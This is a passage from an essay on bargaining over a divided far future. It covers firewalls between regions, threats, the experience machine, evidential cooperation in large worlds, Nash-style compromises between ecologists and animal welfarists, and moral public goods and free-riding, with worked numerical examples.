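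The essay acknowledges that firewalls seem unjust to the people inside them, whose lives are worse than lives further out by most standards of welfare. As a remedy, people who die in the inner regions could move to an outer one if they would endorse this on reflection. Those who believe death should be final would stay dead. Alternatively, a living person could be copied, so that one copy carries on as before and the other moves outward.

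Both remedies require someone to judge what a person would want if she knew the truth, without telling her. Copying her is especially awkward, because lack of consent is one of the main objections to simulating people. The firewall also makes the right to leave useless to the people inside.

### What separation achieves

Separation has some benefits whatever the parties value. People who can't see a neighbour's cruelty are spared the distress of watching it. Separation also keeps missionaries, and the unusually catchy ideas that Forethought worries about, from reaching people who don't want to hear them. A believer who never learns that his neighbours burn his holy book has no reason to start a war over it.

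Threats also become harder to make. To threaten Bob, Alice needs to tell him what she will do, and he needs a way to give her what she demands. A firewall that blocks messages and goods prevents both. In the earlier example, carried-out threats reduced the value of the future from 1 to −0.01. A firewall that prevented half of them would have left it at about 0.5.

Alice could still make her threat before the firewall closes. But once it has closed, she can't collect anything, and carrying out the threat won't frighten anyone else. She would follow through only if she had bound herself to do so in advance.

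A firewall that blocks threats between regions also blocks honest trade. If researchers in one region discovered a painless version of a common program, they couldn't tell the regions that still used the painful one. The parties would have to make all their deals before they separated.

### Wanting to see something and wanting it to be so

Suppose two neighbours of the exotic party, Hugo and Ines, both say they can't bear torture. Hugo wants never to see it or have to think about it, while Ines wants nobody to be tortured. A firewall fully satisfies Hugo, but it does nothing for Ines if the torture continues behind it.

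Nozick's best-known thought experiment, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, tests whether people care about anything besides their own experiences. He imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do.

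In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only 29% of participants said they would plug in, but 53% said they would take a pill with similar effects. Some of the reluctance therefore seems to be about tanks and electrodes.

People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in the machine and could now leave. Most chose to stay when their real life would be in a prison. About half stayed when told only that their real life would be different, or that they were really a rich artist in Monaco.

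Nearly everyone should have left if people cared only about contact with reality, and the rich artist's life should have attracted almost all of them if they cared only about pleasant experiences. The results suggest that people care about reality to some extent, but also about comfort and familiarity, so Nozick's example is weaker evidence than it first appears.

It also leaves out what matters most to Ines. Nozick lets everyone else plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to help them. Someone could accept the machine on those terms and still refuse one that ran on other people's pain.

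A better test for a settlement would offer a choice between two buttons. One ends the torture in a distant galaxy but leaves you convinced that it continues, and the other lets it continue but convinces you that it has stopped. Ines would press the first button and Hugo the second. Few people who campaign against cruelty would want to choose as Hugo does, though some might be tempted.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit finding out. Parfit thought it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, and he used the case against the theory that we benefit whenever any of our desires comes true.

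But Parfit still got what he wanted, even if we agree with him that the recovery did him no good. Similarly, torture behind a firewall may not harm Ines, but it still frustrates what she wants. A planner concerned only with each party's welfare could call the firewall a success, but Ines will decide whether to sign based on her values.

The bargaining suggests that many parties are more like Ines than Hugo. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that people may decide what to do with galaxies they will never visit, so most of what they gain will be moral or ideological. A party that cared only about its own experiences would have little reason to ask for such galaxies.

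The article also distinguishes between a moral good and the "warm glow" of having contributed to it. Only contributors enjoy the glow, whereas everyone who wanted the good gets what they wanted once it exists. A forged report from behind a firewall could give a contributor the glow even if the good was never produced.

*Stratified Utopia* notes that some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Good enough simulations could show each group the building it wants, but the essay holds that simulated sites can't satisfy people committed to the real place.

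### What secrecy costs

Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the exotic party tortures people, and that this would be worth $-D$ to Ines. Her expected loss is

$$qD$$

whether or not she can look. Hugo loses the same amount if he can see into the region, assuming he minds the sight as much as Ines minds the fact. If he can't, he loses nothing.

The calculation changes if secrecy affects $q$. An owner who avoids torture to keep a good reputation may start torturing once nobody is watching. The table gives the expected losses when $D$ is 100. It includes Ravi, who minds the torture as much as Ines does and would lose another 20 through distress if he saw it.

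| | Open, $q$ = 10% | Closed, $q$ = 10% | Closed, $q$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ines | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Ravi | 12 | 10 | 30 |

If secrecy triples the risk, Ines is three times worse off than she was before. Ravi gains from a firewall that leaves the risk unchanged, but only a small increase cancels that out. If seeing the torture would cost him an extra $W$, he prefers the closed arrangement only when the new probability is below

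$$q\left(1+\frac{W}{D}\right),$$

which is 12% here.

Secrecy can also reduce $q$, because some acts achieve their purpose only if others see them. Suppose that, of the original 10%, 6 percentage points come from owners who would torture people to put pressure on objectors, and 4 from owners who would torture for its own sake. A firewall removes the first group's reason to torture. Ines is then better off as long as secrecy raises the second group's contribution from 4 points to less than 10.

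Ines should favour a firewall against neighbours who mainly want to extort her, and oppose one against neighbours who are mainly afraid of being caught. An enforcer who could see past the firewall would help with both kinds of neighbour. But Ines would have to trust the enforcer, because she couldn't tell a true report that all is well from a false one.

The calculation so far assumes that Ines can do nothing about what she sees. If she could pay the exotic party 30 to stop, looking would be valuable. She would see torture 10% of the time and pay 30 to end it, for an average loss of 3 rather than 10. Behind a firewall, she would have to pay without knowing whether there was anything to stop. Paying 30 for certain to avoid an expected loss of 10 would leave her worse off, so she wouldn't pay.

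Not knowing can also make people more hostile. If the true probability is 10% but Ines believes it is 50%, she will act as if she stands to lose 50. She might attack a harmless neighbour she would have left alone if she could have observed them.

An absolute objector may have the least to lose from secrecy. If there are billions of regions and she expects at least one to break the rule anyway, then $q$ is already close to 1 and secrecy can hardly raise it. A firewall also spares her the distress of seeing the violation. She still doesn't get what she wants, but she probably wouldn't under any other arrangement either.

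### An offer to forget

The exotic party might offer Ines a pill that would make her forget its region exists. She would feel better, but by her present values her loss would still be $qD$, and she would no longer try to reduce it. A pill that removed her objection would be no better, because it would leave her content with torture that she now wants to stop. Like Tomasik's Gandhi, she has good reason to refuse.

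A firewall similarly keeps Ines's descendants from ever hearing of the exotic party's region, so they may never object to it. If she expects them to share her values, she should count their ignorance as a loss, because they might otherwise have done something about the torture.

Ines could still accept a pill as part of a trade. Suppose the exotic party's plans involve 100 units of suffering, and she expects that a lifetime of objecting would reduce this to 90. The exotic party wants to avoid a permanently hostile neighbor, so it offers to reduce the suffering to 60 if she takes a pill that permanently removes her objection. By her present values, the benefit of taking the pill is that it prevents 30 more units of suffering than objecting would.

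After taking the pill, Ines won't care whether the exotic party keeps its promise. She should therefore insist that it make the reduction first, in a way it can't reverse, or that someone who still objects be able to enforce the deal.

A party that cares only slightly about other regions might change its values without being paid. Forethought mentions that people could alter themselves to stop valuing a shared moral good, so that they no longer have a reason to contribute to it. Each person who did this would save money and lose very little, but if everyone did it, nobody would fund a good they had all wanted.

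### Cooperating with people one can never observe

Some people care about places so far away that no signal from them will ever arrive. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that these people can cooperate with the inhabitants of such places. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Oesterheld introduces the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D. But each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

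The letter adds that Hofstadter chose players who think in similar ways. If you answer C, you therefore have reason to expect many of the others will too. Your answer doesn't cause theirs, but it is evidence about what people like you decide. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality".

The universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations that we can never contact, and some of their members may reason as we do. Oesterheld imagines a suffering reducer in a world with little suffering left. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world that is already interesting but still full of lonely people and suffering animals. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help the other's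 cause is evidence that the other will do the same.

Even a weak connection between any two agents can matter if there are enough agents. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

This reasoning could in principle hold a non-observation arrangement together. Suppose an owner would lose 5 by giving up a practice that others object to. Each of its neighbours could give up something that this owner values at −40. If the owner's restraint is evidence that raises each neighbour's chance of restraint by $c$, then with $m$ neighbours it should hold back when

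$$40mc > 5.$$

$c$ has to be above 12.5% with one neighbour, but 0.125% is enough with 100. Nobody has to inspect anything. Forethought notes that ECL removes the incentive to free-ride, because an agent that cheats has to expect similar agents to cheat too.

ECL works only for agents like Ines. Oesterheld says participants must care to some extent about the state of the world, not only about their own minds or actions. They must also care about places where other cooperators live. Nothing that happens beyond the firewall could benefit Hugo, so he has no reason to take part.

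Distance may weaken even Ines's concern, however. According to Oesterheld, people tend to feel less strongly about distant things and think about them more abstractly. For example, many people who want to legalise cannabis would still be uncomfortable if their own daughter started smoking it. A firewall that made other regions feel remote might therefore soften some objections. Oesterheld is unsure whether such differences would survive careful reflection, so a settlement that relied on them could fail if people thought harder about it.

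### Doubts about evidential cooperation

Supporters of causal decision theory, on which people should choose according to what their actions cause, would answer D to Hofstadter's letter. They can cite cases where acting on a correlation seems foolish. In an example of Yudkowsky's that Oesterheld discusses, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. But a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, and gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew gum, even though chewing is evidence of having the gene.

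Oesterheld replies that the players in Hofstadter's game are correlated because they use similar reasoning, whereas the gum chewers merely share a gene. A decision theory can take account of the first kind of correlation but not the second. This reply is persuasive for near-copies, but it is much less clear how similar two agents have to be before one's choice is useful evidence about the other's.

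ECL also requires agents who reason alike but want different things. DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) suggests that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Oesterheld thinks that almost any values can go with a given way of making decisions. Researchers at Forethought disagree among themselves about how closely values and ways of making decisions are linked.

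A great deal depends on the answer. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem between agents who are uncertain about each other's values. In a simple version, there are two value systems, and satisfaction grows with the square root of resources. Each agent thinks that a fraction $p$ of the relevant agents hold the other value system, and everyone gives a share $x$ of their resources to the values they don't hold. Each agent's expected satisfaction is then proportional to

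$$(1-p)\sqrt{1-x} + p\sqrt{x}.$$

Choosing the best $x$ gives the following gains over not cooperating.

| Agents expected to hold the other values ($p$) | Share given to the other values ($x$) | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gain falls quickly as $p$ falls because fewer agents can help you and each of them gives less. Treutlein finds that it falls more slowly if satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources. If you are certain that every correlated agent shares your values, you gain nothing from trade.

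The agents also have to settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution might be an obvious choice, but it depends on a baseline, and it is unclear what that should be when nobody actually bargains. Some agents might also do better by cooperating only among themselves, which could break up the wider compromise. Nobody in ECL makes an explicit threat, but Treutlein suggests that threats might still matter if agents choose a compromise by working out how a bargain would have gone.

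Unlike strangers in distant civilisations, the parties to a settlement could learn how their neighbours reason before the firewall closed. This would be an advantage, but it could also weaken the ECL argument for cooperating. Oesterheld points out that our own choice is weaker evidence of what people will do when we have other evidence about their behaviour. If Ines knows her neighbours well enough to predict that they will cheat, her own restraint gives her little reason to expect otherwise. CLR's *Overview* of research on ECL says that ECL is not currently one of the organisation's priorities.

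## One shared policy for all regions instead of a division

A firewall changes what Ines knows about the exotic party's region but not what happens there. The parties could instead bargain directly over what happens and carry out the same policy in every region. This goes further than a universal floor, which rules out a few practices and lets owners choose among the rest. A shared policy also settles what people build, so it matters very little who owns each region.

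### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides are equally matched, so if each values defeat at 0 and victory at 100, a fight has an expected value of 50 for each.

The welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Ecologists may care more about big, majestic animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists would therefore remove insects that the larger animals don't depend on, keep some of every species, and add painless simulations and robot animals (though Tomasik thinks the robots would probably suffer a little too). Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would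 find this about 60% as good as victory, so each side would get roughly 60% of the value of winning.

Dividing the regions would work less well than a shared policy. Suppose large animals account for 60% of what the ecologists value but only 40% of the suffering, and small animals account for the rest of both.

| Outcome | Ecologists | Welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Half the land stays wild and the other half has no animals | 50 | 50 |
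| Large animals everywhere, small ones nowhere | 60 | 60 |
| Small animals everywhere, large ones nowhere | 40 | 40 |

The first outcome gives each side what it could expect from a fight. The second is better for both sides, but drawing a border can't produce it because elephants and termites live in the same places.

The gain depends on the two sides ranking the animals differently. If large animals also accounted for 60% of the suffering, keeping them would give the ecologists 60 and the welfarists 40, and no choice of species could give both sides more than 50.

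### Which compromise to choose

Many compromises would beat fighting for both sides. Tomasik illustrates the best ones with the curve

$$E = 100 - \frac{W^2}{100}$$

where $E$ is the ecologists' score and $W$ the welfarists'. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, gives the ecologists about 63 and the welfarists about 61. A rule that maximised the total would give the ecologists 75 and the welfarists 50. The total would be slightly higher, but the welfarists would gain nothing by signing.

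Power still affects the outcome under the Nash solution. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning a fight, Tomasik calculates that they would get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The theory gives less guidance when there are more than two parties. Tomasik notes that economists have extended Nash's idea to such cases in at least three ways, which can produce different divisions, and some parties may do better by leaving to make a deal among fewer parties.

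In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine tested which kind of compromise people prefer. They asked American adults to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives, or cut the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise".

In one example, the proposals would save the groups these amounts per visit:

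| Proposal | Apple group | Bee group | Cow group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest sum, but proposal three has the largest product. The researchers focused on cases like this, where the two rules lead to different choices. They also varied whether participants saw charts that showed the sums as areas or the products as volumes. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses to the cases where the choices differed.

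| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would give 33% for each. The product was more popular even when the chart favoured the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. But people may have found the task hard without charts. When the same proposal was best under both rules, people picked it in only 42% of responses without charts, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

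This gives some support to Nash-style compromises, which avoid leaving any group with almost nothing. However, every group gained something from every proposal, and nobody had to accept a practice they thought was evil. The participants were also judging a deal between other people, and an ecologist asked to give up half the world's species might answer differently.

### Goods that satisfy several values at once

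A forest with elephants but no termites is a hybrid good. Forethought describes another, in which hedonists and admirers of wisdom could together build a society of people who are both very happy and very wise.

The ability to make a hybrid good also gives a party bargaining power. In another of Tomasik's examples, one party wants only paperclips, while another wants only staples and is half as strong. Two thirds of the resources would go to paperclips and one third to staples. Neither side prefers this split to a fight with the same odds. Suppose someone then designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple party can offer to include paperclips if it gets more than its third. If it gets half the resources, and each unit it uses also produces half a unit's worth of paperclips, the paperclip party ends up with 50% + 25% = 75% of what it could have made with all the resources,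 so both sides do better than under the original split.

But good hybrids may be rare. Two parties with linear values who split everything evenly each get 50% of the most they could have. A hybrid beats the split only if it gives each party more than 50%, and even a perfect one can only double their scores. With 100 parties, an equal split gives each 1%, so the possible gain is much larger. Achieving it, however, would require a single use of matter that is nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes this as unlikely in most cases.

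The more exact each party's ideal is, the harder it is to find a hybrid. Someone who wants happy people probably won't mind if they are also wise, but someone who wants the most pleasure possible from every atom will see any atom devoted to wisdom as a waste. A mind that compromised between pleasure and wisdom might be only 10% as good as each side's ideal, and both sides would then prefer to split the galaxies. Parties whose wants are easily satisfied can tolerate this inefficiency, but parties with linear values lose something in every galaxy.

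Objections make hybrids more attractive. Let $h$ be the fraction of its ideal that each party gets if everyone uses the hybrid, and let $k$ be the cross-region weight, which is now the same for both. An even split is worth $(1-k)/2$ to each party, so both prefer the hybrid when

$$h > \frac{1-k}{2}.$$

Without objections, the hybrid has to be at least half as good as the ideal. If $k$ is 0.8, it only has to be slightly more than 10% as good. If $k$ is 1 or more, both parties prefer any hybrid they consider better than empty space. So the objections that make a division less valuable can make a shared policy worthwhile, provided the hybrid leaves out what each side objects to. Two faiths that each consider the other's worship blasphemous might agree on forests or hospitals everywhere, but not on a temple to both gods.

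### Something everyone wants a little

If the parties all value something else, they may not need to combine what each wants most. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor call such things moral public goods, a term from Paul Christiano. Many people want these goods to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. The economist Milton Friedman made the same point about poverty relief in 1962: "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation".

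In the essay's thought experiment, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with "consensium", the essay's term for something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and doesn't care about other people's copies.

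If they all act alone, they all make copies. Call the value of this 1 for each person. If they all agree to produce consensium, each galaxy is worth only 0.001 to each person, but there are a million of them, so everyone gets

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000.$$

They all do a thousand times better by their own standards. In general, if $N$ people each value their private good $r$ times as much as the shared one, the agreement multiplies everyone's score by $N/r$, so it is worth making only if $N$ is greater than $r$.

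This gain depends entirely on universe-wide values. If each person valued consensium only in their own galaxy, switching would reduce their score from 1 to 0.001. Here everyone benefits from what their neighbours build, whereas in the earlier examples caring about other regions made neighbours worse off.

A more detailed example adds ordinary needs, such as food and shelter, and shows how power affects the result. It has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, and each person values copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as consensium.

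| Who decides | Ordinary needs | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person agrees to spend on consensium comes with a dollar from every other person, for a total of $10 billion. The ruler has nobody to make such a deal with. Forethought therefore sees the argument as a reason to distribute power widely, if people can coordinate. MacAskill and his colleagues are unsure what the real ratio would be, but they think a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

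### Why people may not pay their share

In the example with a million galaxies, someone who breaks the agreement still enjoys the consensium in the other 999,999 galaxies and gets copies of themselves in their own. Their score rises from 1,000 to about 1,001. Everyone has this incentive to free-ride, and if everyone acts on it, they all score 1 again.

People could sign an assurance contract, under which each pays only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride on it, but a single refusal voids it. Even if each of a million people were independently 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that all of them would sign is only about 0.005%.

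A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but brings back the temptation to free-ride. Forethought models 1,000 people who value consensium 1% as much as their private good. If at least 90% sign, each signatory pays $1. A contract that just meets the threshold gives everyone 900 × 0.01 = $9 worth of value, including those who didn't sign. A person's signature therefore helps them only if exactly 899 others sign. They then gain $8 by signing, whereas if at least 900 others sign, they waste $1. They are indifferent when

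$$8 \times \Pr(\text{exactly 899 others sign}) = \Pr(\text{at least 900 others sign}).$$

This happens when each person signs with about 89.5% probability, which gives the contract only about a 33% chance of succeeding. In a larger group of 100 million people who value consensium 0.1% as much as their private good, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value consensium only 0.001% as much, the contract succeeds about 0.001% of the time, even though success would give each person $900 of value for $1.

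The economist Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, is more hopeful. Forethought explains that his contracts pay signatories a small amount if the contract fails, which gives people a stronger incentive to sign. In his model, contributing is the best choice whatever others do. MacAskill and his colleagues reply that people free-ride because they hope the contract will succeed without them, and the payment doesn't change that. This objection is strong when the threshold is below 100%, but a contract that needs every signature can still fail if one eccentric refuses to sign.

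The essay also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-off arrangement, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes. Schemes with several rounds, in which people see who has already contributed, might do better, but MacAskill and his colleagues have studied these less.

Better technology might make things worse by letting people remove their own desire for the shared good. To discourage this, the organisers could announce that they will still ask everyone who ever wanted the good to contribute, and will cancel the project if anyone refuses. But then each side would have an incentive to commit first. Evidential cooperation avoids this problem, but only among people who accept its reasoning.

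### The case against fragmented government

Governments pay for public goods by taxing people whether or not they want the goods. Forethought thinks this is still the best method, and warns against futures in which individuals have total control of their own resources, or millions of independent states have no way to make each other contribute. A territorial settlement could easily produce either. Each owner would be free to make copies of themselves, and none of them would get the thousandfold gain.

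The parties could keep their regions but each contribute a share of their galaxies to a common use. In the example with a million galaxies, a contribution of 1% would leave each person with 0.99 from their own copies and provide 10,000 galaxies of consensium, worth 10 to each of them. Everyone's score would rise from 1 to about 11. A party that wanted almost complete control of its region might agree to contribute that little.

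A tax can also be unfair to a minority, which may have to pay for things it doesn't value while nobody funds what it does value. A body that can collect taxes from every galaxy also has some of the power that made a universal enforcer dangerous. Forethought's argument gives the parties a reason to accept that risk only if they want some of the same things.

### When people's preferences undermine the argument

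MacAskill and his colleagues think linear preferences are plausible for very rich people, but they are very unsure. They find that, under the preferences they check, coordination either raises spending on shared goods or leaves it unchanged. Distributing power widely can reduce that spending.

The table gives an example of each kind of preference for a group of 100 people. Each percentage is the share of all resources that goes to the shared good.

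| Preferences | One ruler | 100 people acting separately | 100 people acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the private good worth 10 times as much | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Satisfaction from each good grows with the square root of spending | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Private wants come first but have a limit | 99.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone gives 10%, whatever the price | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, the ruler soon has most of what he wants for himself and spends half his resources on the shared good. If a hundred people each have a hundredth of his wealth, they are still meeting their own wants, so they contribute very little to the shared good unless they coordinate.

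In the third row, there are 200 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for themselves before spending anything on the shared good. The ruler needs only one unit, but a hundred people need 100 in total. Acting together doesn't help because, in this example, even a hundredfold return isn't enough to make people give up their private unit.

People today may best fit the last row. Forethought notes that they rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. If future people are the same, they won't devote more resources to consensium even if an agreement lets them produce a million times as much of it from the same resources.

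Shared goods can also divide people into rival groups. Suppose a nationalist values a benefit to his nation 100 times as much as consensium, and has a billion fellow nationalists in a population of 10 billion. He prefers to coordinate with the nationalists, because the whole population is only ten times as large. Another coalition might fund harsh punishments or vast nature reserves. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits, since most people's values aren't directly opposed. Someone who wants to reduce suffering has more reason to worry, because a coalition of nature lovers could fill many more planets with wild animals than its members would acting alone.

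### Harms that many people dislike

The same reasoning can apply to harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes between contributing resources to a joint project and refraining from harmful acts such as polluting. People can free-ride in either case.

Suppose a million owners each save 1 unit of resources by running a program that suffers instead of a painless one, and each suffering program is as bad for every owner as losing 0.001 units. An owner who switches alone gives up 1 unit and gains 0.001, so nobody does. If they all switch, each gives up 1 unit and gains 1,000. Even people who care very little about suffering should therefore support a ban. Nobody has to pay them to switch, because each benefits from the others switching too. A strict negative utilitarian with few resources might achieve more by organising this agreement than by buying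 out owners one at a time.

This works because the owners dislike the suffering and have only a weak interest in causing it, so it can fail when some of them value the practice highly. Suppose 1,000 owners engage in a practice that they value highly and don't mind in others, while a million other people each lose 0.001 units of value from each case. Each of those people then loses 1 unit, for a total loss of a million units.

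| Value of the practice to each of the 1,000 owners | Total value to them | Cost to each of the million people of compensating them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

In the first case, each of the million people could pay 0.5 to avoid a loss of 1, and the owners would be no worse off. However, each person would prefer to let the others pay, so they may need a tax. In the second case, each would have to pay 2 to avoid a loss of 1. They might still vote for a ban unless they had to compensate the owners. Even in the first case, no deal is possible if the owners consider the practice sacred and refuse any payment.

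Coordination might also make a group easier to threaten with something that all its members dislike. Forethought doubts that this would cancel out the benefits of coordination for the group, but thinks it could be bad for people who mainly want to prevent harm. A strict negative utilitarian would face the extra threats but see no value in the flourishing civilisations that everyone else had created.
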